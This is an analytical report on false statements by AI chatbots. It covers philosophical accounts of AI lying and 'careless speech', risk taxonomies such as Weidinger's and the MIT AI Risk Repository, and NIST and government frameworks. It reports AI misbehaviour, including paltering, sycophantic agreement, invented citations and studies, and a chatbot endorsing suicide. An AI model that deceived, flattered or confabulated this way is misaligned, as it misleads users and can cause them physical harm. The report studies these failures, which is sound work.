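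*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides evidence that this adjustment can backfire. The researchers built an index of indifference to truth and a test of 2,400 scenarios spanning 100 AI assistants. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made bullshit significantly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step also increased some kinds of bullshit, including paltering (misleading people with true statements). Evidently, post-training can fail to make a model more truthful even when truth is one of its aims.

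The dispute also depends on what a chatbot is for. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on philosophical theories of function to argue that the critique by Hicks and colleagues has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. One of these theories, Larry Wright's, holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. If so, imitating human writing may be only part of a chatbot's function. Companies keep and refine chatbots partly because the answers are often correct, and a chatbot that wrote only fluent nonsense would lose its customers. This is a good reason to doubt that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit. It does not show that the pond story wasn't, because ChatGPT apparently produced that story without any check.

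Routledge also argues that, in education, the word undermines efforts to reduce the harms of AI and obscures possible benefits. That is a reason to choose a different word, but a missing check would be a defect whatever we called it.

### Whose word does the user take?

Someone who asserts that Major fell in a pond presents the claim as true, and other people can blame her if she had no grounds for it. Philosophers use "testimony" for what people learn by taking another person's word. If a chatbot cannot assert anything, then a user who believes ChatGPT's story about the pond has not taken its word for it.

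Fisher's point about the wind supports this conclusion, since asserting requires intentions and a chatbot may have none. A sentence can still convey information without an intention behind it. Fisher agrees that "The capital of France is Paris", in reply to a question, conveys exactly that by the conventions of English. But conveying information is different from vouching for it. For example, a departure board conveys that the train leaves at noon, but it is the railway company that vouches for the time.

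*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* attributes to the philosophers Flenady and Sparrow the view that only a moral agent can transmit knowledge, and replies that people have learned from tools without agency for centuries. This is true of thermometers and textbooks, but those were calibrated or written by people, and a particular sentence from a chatbot may not have been checked by anyone.

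This affects whom a user can reasonably trust. People are annoyed when a shelf collapses but feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, because trusting a person includes expecting her to take her obligations seriously. The people who wrote ChatGPT's training text are poor candidates for this kind of trust, since they never addressed the user and probably never mentioned a pond. The company is a better candidate because it chose the training, decided the system was ready and invited people to use it.

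A company may try to avoid this responsibility with a disclaimer. In 2023, Wachter and colleagues collected several disclaimers and the advertising that accompanied them. Microsoft promised users of its Bing chatbot "an actual answer", and warned elsewhere that responses might sound convincing but be incomplete or inaccurate. Such a warning reduces what the company vouches for, but it is hard to see why it should cancel the promise entirely. A German court took a similar view of Google's autocomplete in a 2013 defamation case, reasoning that users expect the suggestions to have some real connection with the name they type.

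A company can also be at fault when none of its staff has been dishonest. Evans and colleagues imagine a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. We might say that the company has lied, although she has not.

### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues also blame the company. They call the output "careless speech", meaning speech that lacks appropriate care for truth, and attribute the carelessness to the decisions of the people who supply the model, because only people can take care.

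Text counts as careless speech if a model generates it in reply to a factual prompt, an average user would reasonably take it as truthful, and it has at least one of seven defects. The text may contain errors or inventions, rely on one school of thought, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, cite no sources, cite sources unrelated to the claim, or summarise its sources wrongly. The pond story clearly qualifies, but the authors worry more about subtle errors that only an expert would notice. For example, ChatGPT once listed explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing personal data under EU law, when it is only one of several.

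Their case for a new legal duty runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies that supply language models decide how much weight to give truth against goals such as helpfulness and profit, and people tend to believe confident answers.
2. The resulting errors misinform individuals and gradually wear away the knowledge that a society shares.
3. EU law provides little remedy. Its duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions or public bodies, and its liability rules mostly require a specific injury that the victim can prove.
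4. The law already restricts businesses to protect public goods such as health and the environment.
5. Lawmakers should therefore require these companies to minimise careless speech.

The duty would require a company to bring its models closer to reliable sources, draw on a wider range of them, report to public institutions on how it does so, and involve the public in decisions on contentious topics. The company would not have to guarantee that every sentence is true. A summary from the University of Oxford (2024) adds that companies would have to be open about their training data and build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers.

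The main difficulty is the breadth of the definition. A chatbot that answers "The capital of France is Paris" without citing a source seems to have produced careless speech. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an output qualifies. This is a problem for a legal duty, because a company needs to know when it has broken the law. They could reply that their account of truth is procedural. A regulator could ask whether a company had tested for errors, corrected those it knew about and published the results, without ruling on each answer. This would make the duty easier to enforce but weaker, because a company could follow every procedure and still supply a chatbot that often misled people.

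The argument also depends on a prediction about shared knowledge. Wachter and colleagues say that a full account of the communal harms is not yet possible, and a later section examines the evidence so far.

### Judging statements without settling beliefs

Evans and colleagues propose a standard that applies to the statement itself. They distinguish two properties that a system might have:

- **Truthful:** for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
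- **Honest:** for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then the system believes *S*.

A system that believed in Major's fall and described it would be honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues think that honesty, the standard we usually apply to people, would be a poor rule for AI on its own. A developer who wanted to deceive could build a system whose beliefs nobody could identify. An honesty rule might also encourage delusion. Suppose training rewards a sales chatbot for claiming that a phone is waterproof and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs. The chatbot can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe that the phone is waterproof.

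They argue for truthfulness because outsiders must be able to check a public standard. Outsiders can often compare a statement with the facts, but they would find it hard to discover the beliefs behind it or trace its effects on everyone who read it, some of whom would not know they had been misled. The standard should therefore apply to what the system stated.

No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. Even a statement that is more likely true than false may breach the standard if its wording suggests much more confidence than is warranted.

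The pond story shows how the test would work. When Fisher repeated her question in November 2023, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident. Other users could still get invented accounts, but the November reply suggests that a system of that period could recognise the story as baseless, so the October version was probably a negligent falsehood.

Any such standard requires someone to decide what is likely to be false. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggest focusing on egregious falsehoods, keeping judgements open to revision and letting systems express unusual views tentatively. For example, a system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. These safeguards would limit the damage from a mistaken judgement, but would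 not prevent a government from appointing evaluators who share its views.

The standard also permits true statements that mislead, such as the paltering that *Machine Bullshit* measured. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could ask follow-up questions. A customer could ask whether an independent auditor would judge that the chatbot had misled her in the last three minutes, and a false "no" would break the standard. This could help a customer who is already suspicious, but someone who has been successfully misled may see no reason to ask.

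### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that people can be wronged as knowers when they are less likely than others to be believed or understood. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, a gap in a society's shared concepts makes it hard for someone to understand or explain her own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, many women struggled to describe what was happening to them at work.

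*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends both ideas. A model can amplify socially biased views from its training data, and people can deliberately use one to create testimonial injustice. A model can also lack the concepts needed to interpret some people's experiences, or make access to knowledge more unequal.

Medicine provides an example of amplified prejudice. Wachter and colleagues count disproved medical prejudices as careless speech, such as the belief that Black people have thicker skin and feel less pain. Suppose a chatbot repeats this to a junior doctor, who then discounts a Black patient's report of severe pain. Doubting a speaker because of a prejudice about her race wrongs her, and the chatbot's answer contributed to that wrong by helping to cause the doubt. The doctor holds the false belief, but the main victim is the patient, who may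 never have used a chatbot.

A critic could say that Fricker's concept does not apply to the chatbot because it neither listened to the patient nor held a prejudice against her. Kay and colleagues can reply that they describe generative AI as complicit in the injustice, and that a system can contribute to a wrong that people commit. The doctor is still responsible for dismissing the patient, and the company may share responsibility if testing could have revealed the error.

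This account explains why two equally false answers can differ morally. The pond story is an error about a powerful man whom people still take seriously, while the answer about pain makes it harder for people who ask for pain treatment to get it. But because the account concerns unfair treatment, it explains little about falsehoods that mislead everyone equally.

### Wrong without a false belief

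If another user gets the pond story and does not believe it, she has not suffered Wachter and colleagues' "harm of being misinformed", which requires an inaccurate belief. The story still violates Evans and colleagues' truthfulness standard, because they designed that standard to disregard how listeners react. But violating a standard does not always wrong a particular person.

A stronger case involves risk. Suppose a chatbot confidently gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, but she doubts it and a pharmacist corrects the error. Many people think that a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he narrowly misses, because he had no right to put them in danger. Perhaps the company wronged the patient in the same way. The fact that she lost nothing does not settle the question, since the pedestrians lost nothing either. Every useful product carries some risk, so the wrong is better judged by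 how serious the risk was and how easily the company could have reduced it. On this view, the patient may have a complaint, though the reader of the pond story probably does not.

Disbelief can also be harmful. Evans and colleagues point out that people who cannot reliably tell true statements from false ones can avoid believing the falsehoods only by disbelieving truths as well. A user who has seen many invented stories may ignore a correct warning about her medicine. This is an epistemic harm even though she has not accepted any falsehood, because she has become less able to learn from a source that is sometimes right.

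The opposite case is a true belief reached by luck. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. His belief is true, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time. A user who asks a language model for a stranger's birthday and receives a lucky guess is in a similar position. Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers" because their true answers result from probability and human feedback, without any intent to tell the truth.

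Some philosophers would reply that a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whatever the process was for. A chatbot that almost always names capital cities correctly is reliable in a way that a stopped clock is not. But the same chatbot may be unreliable about obscure birthdays while sounding equally confident. A user can therefore gain knowledge of France's capital but only a lucky true belief about a stranger's birthday, without noticing the difference. In the second case, the company is at fault for letting the user mistake a guess for a well-grounded answer, and equally so whether the guess is right or wrong.

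### What a developer would do differently

The accounts lead to different verdicts on these cases and to different repairs.

| Account | False answer that nobody believes | Answer that is true by luck | What a developer would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "lies" (Evans and colleagues) | Still a lie if selected for benefit and not for truth | Not a lie | Avoid training on sales or clicks without also rewarding truth |
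| Mindless bullshitting (Fisher) | Still bullshitting if unchecked | Still bullshitting if unchecked | Check factual answers, or pass the question to a search or calculation tool |
| Assertion and testimony | Nobody has taken anyone's word | The user trusted a claim that nobody had checked | Make clear which answers the company stands behind |
| Careless speech | Careless, but nobody is misinformed | Careless if it lacks sources or signs of uncertainty | Show sources and confidence, and use a wider range of sources |
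| Truthfulness standard | Still a violation if negligent | A violation if it was recognisably too likely to be false | Train models to abstain or hedge when unsure, and let outsiders test them |
| Epistemic injustice | Unequal access to knowledge can remain | A correct answer can still leave out some people's experience | Test answers about marginalised groups, and widen access to good systems |

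Some of these changes conflict. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will avoid many negligent falsehoods, but it may also abstain most often about people whose lives are poorly documented. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that if safety rules stop models from discussing violence against ethnic groups, repeated refusals could help erase that violence from history. Hedging also has limits, and Evans and colleagues compare constant caveats to the long terms of service that most customers ignore. A developer who checks medical answers against outdated textbooks would satisfy Fisher's definition, but the chatbot could still tell the junior doctor that Black patients feel less pain.

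## How research taxonomies classify false outputs

Before a developer can choose among these repairs, someone has to recognise the problem and decide who should handle it. A risk taxonomy, an ordered set of categories for the ways AI may cause harm, can help with both. Researchers have published dozens since 2020. They classify the same false answer differently because some sort by what is wrong with the output, and others by who caused the problem or what the victim lost.

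An invented exchange from Weidinger and colleagues is a good test case for classifying false outputs. A user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether her health is at risk. The chatbot tells her that she is probably just hungover, but her symptoms are those of an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel, and she needs an ambulance.

### Six areas and 21 risks

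Weidinger and colleagues compiled their taxonomy between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They drew risks from computer science, linguistics, social science, civil society groups, news reports and their own experience. They left out harms from training a model, risks specific to one application, and risks that would require capabilities several years away.

| Area | Where the risk comes from | Risks listed |
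|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust or abusive language in its training text | 4 |
| Information hazards | The model outputs private or dangerous facts that are in its training text or follow from it | 3 |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality information | 3 |
| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm on purpose | 4 |
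| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the system and may misjudge or mistakenly trust it | 3 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | 4 |

The taxonomy classifies a harmful statement mainly by whether it is true and whether someone meant to do harm with it. The new address of a woman hiding from her former partner is an information hazard because it is true. A false answer about hangovers is a misinformation harm if nobody meant to do harm with it. If a fraudster has a model write fake medical advice to sell a useless pill, the text belongs under malicious uses, which also include disinformation.

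But these questions define only three of the six areas. The conversational format defines the interaction harms, so the case of a patient who believes the hangover answer because the chatbot sounds like a person could also belong there. A misleading answer can also count as discrimination. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot defines a family as a man and a woman who get married and have children. The paper classifies this under "exclusionary norms" because it denies that other families exist, but it is also a bad definition.

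The entries in the misinformation area differ by consequence. The first covers spreading false or misleading information, where the damage is a false belief. The second covers material harm, for example from bad medical or legal advice. The third covers leading users to unethical or illegal acts, as when a husband asks what to do about constant arguments and the chatbot cites an invented study in favour of "physical escalation". The hangover answer moves from the first entry to the second when the patient decides to stay at home, even though the chatbot's output is the same.

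### What "observed" means

Weidinger and colleagues label a risk "observed" if it has already appeared and "anticipated" if further work is needed to show that it occurs in the real world. They label all three misinformation risks "observed", but the examples behind those labels fall short of evidence of harm.

For false information, the paper cites tests in which GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, often named a common place such as America when the right answer was a rare one. For material harm, it cites a test by medical practitioners of a chatbot built on GPT-3, which answered "I think you should" when a fictitious patient asked whether to commit suicide. For unethical acts, it cites the finding that GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour. No real patient took the advice, and the test of virtues involved no users, so in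 this report's terms, researchers had observed a technical failure and anticipated the harm.

The "anticipated" label for disinformation, if wrong, understates the evidence. The taxonomy itself describes a student whose blog post, written by GPT-3 with little or no editing, reached the top of Hacker News, where few readers noticed that a person hadn't written it. Because real people read the text and were deceived, this case is closer to harm than any of the examples for misinformation. The examples are therefore a better guide than the labels to whether anyone has been hurt.

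### The versions of 2022 and 2023

A shorter version of the taxonomy followed in 2022. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its list of risks. The 2022 version keeps the six areas, with small changes of name, and distinguishes misinformation more explicitly from disinformation by saying that misinformation arises "without malicious intent of the user". It moves disinformation from "anticipated" to "observed", but still lists overreliance, the risk that users rely too much on a system because it seems human, as "anticipated". The misinformation area no longer includes unethical and illegal acts, which leaves false belief and material harm. Private and other sensitive information no longer have separate entries, so the only information hazards listed are leaking such information and correctly inferring it.

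The 2023 follow-up, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, distinguishes three layers at which researchers can evaluate a risk: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

Errors like the hangover answer could be studied at each layer. At the capability layer, a researcher could give the model a thousand descriptions of symptoms and count the wrong answers. At the layer of human interaction, she could show the answers to volunteers and record how many would still call an ambulance. At the layer of systemic impact, she could study whether more patients arrive at emergency departments too late, or whether the public has begun to doubt sound medical advice.

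The layers separate technical failure from societal harm, unlike the six areas of the 2021 taxonomy, where one heading covers a false sentence, an injured reader and a society that has lost trust in shared information. Researchers can keep that heading and use the layers to specify which of the three they measured. The layers indicate where to look for evidence, but they do not explain how a failure at one layer leads to harm at the next.

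### Sorting by the harm that people suffer

Shelby, Rismani and others, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), sort problems by the harm people suffer. Slattery and colleagues draw on that work to describe what can happen when a system serves some groups badly. People may be unable to use it, have to put in extra effort, feel shut out, or end up with worse outcomes. One flaw in the training data could cause all of these harms, but they affect people differently and need different remedies.

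The hangover answer has no fixed category when outputs are sorted by the harm they cause. A patient who reaches hospital a day late because of it is harmed physically. Another patient, whose dialect the chatbot handles poorly, may have learned to check every answer with a nurse, which takes up her time. A third who dismisses the answer and calls an ambulance suffers no harm, so there is nothing to classify.

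This suits a regulator or court deciding what a victim is owed. It is less useful to an engineer who has a faulty answer but does not yet know of any victim. For example, when Slattery and colleagues matched the Shelby taxonomy to their own categories, they found entries on false information and overreliance but none on failures of the system itself.

### How the MIT AI Risk Repository was built

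By 2024 there were so many taxonomies of AI risk that Slattery and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to collect them. They searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks and found 17,288 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations later raised the total to 74, from which the team copied 1,725 risks word for word.

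The researchers then categorised the risks using "best-fit framework synthesis", which starts with an existing scheme. They sorted a batch of entries, revised the scheme to accommodate those that did not fit, and repeated the process. They started with Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy because it was broad and widely cited. The entries that fitted worst concerned system failures, security attacks, competition between developers and weak governance, so the team added categories for these. After three rounds they had a "domain taxonomy" of seven domains and 24 subdomains. The seventh domain covers system safety, failures and limitations, while Weidinger's six areas had no separate heading for technical failure.

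Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting point creates a particular "lens". Starting with the Shelby taxonomy might well have led to different domains.

The domains describe hazards and harms. A separate "causal taxonomy", which the team developed from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, records how each risk is supposed to arise. It has three parts:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
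- **Intent:** whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Across the whole database, the documents attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They describe 35% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and place 62% after deployment.

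Under the causal taxonomy, the hangover answer would probably count as caused by AI, unintentional and occurring after deployment. Entries about false information mostly follow this pattern, with 87% listing the AI system as the cause. In the subdomain that includes disinformation, 72% list humans as the cause and 89% describe the outcome as intentional. The taxonomy thus keeps Weidinger's distinction between accident and malice.

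Slattery and colleagues' classification is less useful for showing what companies contribute. Only 4% of the entries on false information list a human cause. Wachter and colleagues, whose argument about careless speech is in the previous section, would object that people decided how to train the model and when to sell it. The coders followed the wording of each document, so the 4% reflects how the documents describe false outputs, not who is responsible for them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies cases caused by both.

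### How "information hazards" disappeared

Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy still had an area called "Information Hazards", but the Repository has no such domain. Slattery and colleagues describe the change in their supplementary notes. After the first round of sorting, they renamed the heading "Information & Security", combined leaking and inferring information into a single entry, and added an entry for attacks on AI systems. After the second round, they renamed the heading "Privacy & security". They explain that they changed several labels to make them apply beyond language models, but they give no specific reason for changing this one.

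In the final version, attacks and vulnerabilities account for 7% of all risks in the database and breaches of privacy for 5%, so most of the renamed domain has little to do with Bostrom's idea of information hazards. No single category now covers harmful true statements. The address of the woman in hiding belongs under privacy. A list of a hospital's unpatched software vulnerabilities belongs under cyberattacks if someone uses it in an attack. An accurate answer about suicide methods would probably go under "exposure to toxic content", which includes unsafe advice. A correct diagnosis of a fatal illness, read alone at night, fits none of these categories well.

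Neither taxonomy records whether a harmful statement is true. Instructions for a weapon, for example, go in the same subdomain whether or not they contain errors. Readers therefore cannot use the Repository to compare how much attention researchers give to harmful truths and to falsehoods.

### How often general taxonomies mention misinformation

Misinformation is the least common of the seven domains: Slattery and colleagues found it in 47% of the documents, and it accounts for 5% of the risks. "System safety, failures and limitations" appears in 78% of documents and accounts for 26% of risks. Within the misinformation domain, false or misleading information appears in 37% of documents. "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", the entry closest to societal harm, appears in 16% of documents and accounts for 1% of risks.

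The figures measure which risks taxonomies list, so they don't show that false outputs are a small problem. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is. They also excluded any document devoted to one kind of risk, so even a detailed taxonomy of hallucinations would not count.

The 5% depends heavily on how finely authors divide their subjects. A document with one entry for misinformation and 60 for different security attacks adds only one misinformation category out of 61, even if its author thinks misinformation matters most. The history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) suggests that this can affect the totals. The first version, in August 2024, took about 770 categories from 43 documents, or roughly 18 each. In April 2025 the team added about 600 from nine documents, or roughly 67 each. The share of documents that cover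 a subject is a better guide to how much attention it gets, because each document counts once.

The 16% figure probably understates how many authors have considered pollution of the information ecosystem, because the team gave each risk only its single most relevant category, although they accept that many risks span several. For example, Weidinger and colleagues warned in their 2021 taxonomy that misinformation could increase distrust, undermine a society's "shared epistemology" and damage democratic decisions. They put this warning inside an entry about false information, and the Repository does not list the 2021 taxonomy among the documents that cover pollution of the information ecosystem, though it does list the 2023 version. The figure does suggest that few authors gave the problem an entry of its own.

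### One wrong answer, several categories

Under the Repository's definitions, the hangover answer could fit at least three subdomains. Subdomain 3.1 covers incorrect information that leads to false beliefs and then to physical harm. Subdomain 5.1, on overreliance and unsafe use, mentions harm from using AI inappropriately in a medical emergency. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that fail to perform reliably, especially in critical applications. The answer arguably also fits subdomain 1.2, on toxic content, because its longer description includes "misleading high-risk advice".

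| Subdomain | What went wrong, on this reading | Entries that name AI as the cause | Entries that name humans | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | The chatbot told the patient something false | 87% | 4% | 37% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | The patient trusted a chatbot in an emergency | 23% | 45% | 33% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | The model could not do the task | 66% | 18% | 56% |

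The same case could fit any of these rows, because the coders followed each document's wording. "Chatbots give false medical advice" would go in 3.1 and "patients trust chatbots too much" in 5.1. The choice affects who seems to be at fault. Entries on overreliance list humans as the cause about twice as often as AI, while entries on false information hardly ever list humans. The rows also differ in timing. For lack of capability, 22% of entries place the risk before deployment, when a developer could still fix it, compared with 4% for false information and none for overreliance.

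Overlap between the three subdomains can be useful. They correspond roughly to different steps in the chain from output to harm, and a hospital that wants to prevent a repeat of the incident should look at all of them. Slattery and colleagues recommend the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and a checklist can safely include the same danger three times. But overlap can make counts inconsistent when researchers apply the scheme to real incidents, as some do. If one analyst files every case like the hospital's under 3.1 and another files them under 7.3, their totals will differ even though they read the same reports.

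It is unknown whether analysts would disagree. Slattery and colleagues state that they have not tested whether people outside the team can use the categories reliably. One member of the team coded each risk and discussed it with the others where relevant. In a trial, two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 articles, but the trial did not test whether they would classify risks the same way.

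A test would be simple to run. Give two outsiders the same cases and compute Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 wrong medical answers into categories 3.1, 5.1 and 7.3, use each category equally often, and agree on 60 answers. They would agree on about 33 by chance, so κ is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.4. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.4, small differences between the category totals would mean little.

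### Separate lists for AI ethics and AI safety

The categories also follow a division between research communities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The safety papers came from an earlier collection and from safety laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a separate list of risks for each field, partly adapting Weidinger's 2021 areas. The ethics list has 60 risks in six groups, and the safety list has 56 in seven. One of them then read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three risks.

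The ethics list includes AI-driven political polarisation and emotional over-reliance on AI. The safety list includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and brittle representations, a weakness in what a model has learned. If the patient had suggested the hangover herself and the chatbot had agreed with her out of sycophancy, the reason for its answer would be on the safety list. If she believed the answer because she had come to depend on the chatbot for company, that reason would be on the ethics list, under emotional over-reliance. A researcher who read only one of the literatures could miss one of these reasons.

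When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied both lists to all the papers, they found shared concerns, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and malicious use. False information is not itself one of the seven shared risks they describe. The split is also sharp partly because of their method. To keep the data manageable, they treated every paper as either ethics or safety and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to combine the two, as a separate field.

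They also had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the concerns of both. These scores placed 95.4% of the papers in a group they call disengaged. The researchers scored 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's, with kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures do not represent independent agreement. The sorting of papers by risk had no such check and rests on one person's judgement.

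Of the 163 papers that engaged or combined concerns, about three-quarters in each field discussed what safety tests can establish. One ethics paper argues that evaluations can measure what a model does but not its effect on "human perception and behavior". A safety paper similarly argues that a detector meant to find truthfulness inside a model may have picked up something else about the sentence, such as whether it contains the word "not".

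## How governments, standards bodies and AI companies classify false outputs

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies sort harmful outputs into categories, as researchers do, but they also attach required tasks to some of those categories. A company may have to test a model for one kind of danger before release and be free to ignore another. How an output is classified therefore helps determine who has to act, and whether anyone does. In research, the classification mainly affects how many errors are counted in each category.

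Four invented cases illustrate the differences. A chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a heart drug. Another gives a violent man the correct new address of the woman who left him. A third writes a fake news article, at a user's request, claiming that a bank has run out of money. In the fourth case, thousands of small errors in AI-written leaflets, summaries and answers over ten years lead a town's residents to stop believing even accurate public notices.

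### NIST's separate risks for errors, deception and weapons

NIST published its guidance on generative AI in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. It lists 12 risks, and four of them cover most harmful statements:

- Confabulation is "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users.
- Information integrity concerns content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, hides uncertainty, or could serve large campaigns of disinformation and misinformation.
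- The risk from weapons information is that AI makes it easier to obtain or assemble dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Data privacy covers leaking, disclosing or misusing personal data, and working out who an anonymous person is.

The wrong dose is a confabulation, the address is a privacy breach and the fake article is a threat to information integrity.

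NIST also links each risk to qualities of a trustworthy system. It lists "valid and reliable" for confabulation and information integrity, but not for privacy or weapons information. This fits the distinction between harmful falsehoods and harmful truths, because greater accuracy reduces only the falsehoods.

NIST's definition of confabulation covers factual errors as well as answers that contradict the user's prompt or the model's own earlier statements. NIST says a model may also invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer, which can make people trust that answer more. But it notes that users may want a system to make things up when generating images or sound.

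A footnote suggests one way to group the risks by cause. It puts confabulation under technical risks, and information integrity and weapons information under misuse by humans. Its group of societal risks contains only privacy, environmental damage and intellectual property. (Privacy appears in all three groups.)

The town's slow loss of trust does not fit this grouping well. NIST's description of information integrity includes unintended falsehoods, especially those from confabulation, and warns that false content may erode public trust in true evidence. But an organisation that followed the footnote would classify this harm as misuse and might look only for propagandists. The footnote also lists over-reliance under misuse, although a patient who trusts a chatbot too much is not misusing it in the ordinary sense. NIST acknowledges that some risks cut across the groups.

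NIST's guidance is voluntary. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and leaves each organisation to decide how much effort a risk deserves. NIST also says that the scale and impact of confabulation are difficult to estimate. A hospital could therefore decide that the risk of its chatbot giving wrong doses is minor, and do nothing about it, without breaking any NIST rule.

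### The instruction to remove "misinformation"

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan argues that AI will strongly affect how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy must not interfere with free speech. It also calls for the federal government to buy AI that reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

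The revision is unfinished. In a notice on the online edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST repeats the instruction and says that a new version is in progress. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the plan.

The instruction mentions the general framework but not the 2024 companion on generative AI, so it is unclear whether NIST will change both. If it does, the wrong dose would still be classified as confabulation, because the definition of that category does not contain the word "misinformation". The fake article could stay under information integrity as disinformation. Of the four cases, the town's loss of trust would be the most likely to end up without a category, because NIST uses "misinformation" for falsehoods that spread widely without anyone intending to deceive.

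The plan still covers some concerns about false content, but under other names. The same NIST presentation lists a task to consider turning a deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline, and another to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Both tasks are relevant to AI-made falsehoods, but neither addresses errors such as giving the wrong dose for a patient.

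Removing the word "misinformation" from NIST's guidance would lift no legal restriction on speech, because the guidance never required anyone to delete anything, and it would take away a prompt for companies to test for misinformation. One reasonable argument for removing the word is that an agency that maintains such a category may have to decide which claims belong in it, and could favour the government's own opinions. Evans and colleagues had a similar worry about the evaluators who would enforce their truthfulness standard. This worry applies much more to disputed political claims than to drug doses, which any pharmacist can check.

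### One error in two parts of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how they arise: misuse by people with bad intentions, malfunctions of AI systems, and systemic risks from the wide use of AI across society. The report informs policymakers and imposes no duties, but it discusses possible remedies for each risk, which different people would be responsible for carrying out.

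The report classes hallucination as a malfunction and covers it in a section on reliability, which it defines as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user". The wrong dose is a reliability failure under this definition, but the fake article is not, because the chatbot did what its user wanted. The report's examples of hallucination include legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents, a made-up reduced fare for bereaved passengers, and inaccurate medical information. These failures have already caused harm, including misdiagnoses and financial losses.

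Most of the remedies in this section are for developers, who can connect a model to a database to look up facts, train it to be more factual, or expose it to difficult inputs during training. An organisation that deploys the model can first try it in a restricted setting.

The fake article belongs to a section on influence and manipulation, which the report places under misuse. Manipulation here means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest argument to lead people to beliefs they would endorse. According to the report, researchers disagree about where the line falls between the two. A reader who believes the bank story because it looks like real journalism has fairly clearly been manipulated, since she does not know that its author invented it.

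The section also covers unintended harm. Chatbots trained to hold users' attention may end up reinforcing harmful beliefs. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, also fits here. If a patient says she thinks the right dose is ten tablets and the chatbot wrongly agrees because of this tendency, the error could count as either unintended manipulation or a reliability failure.

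The report discusses hallucination again under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy. Autonomy includes the competence to understand a situation and reason about it, which is harder with bad information. The report warns that AI systems may introduce "subtle errors" into the large amounts of text they generate, and so lower the quality of the information people rely on. The section also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated answers and discount evidence against them.

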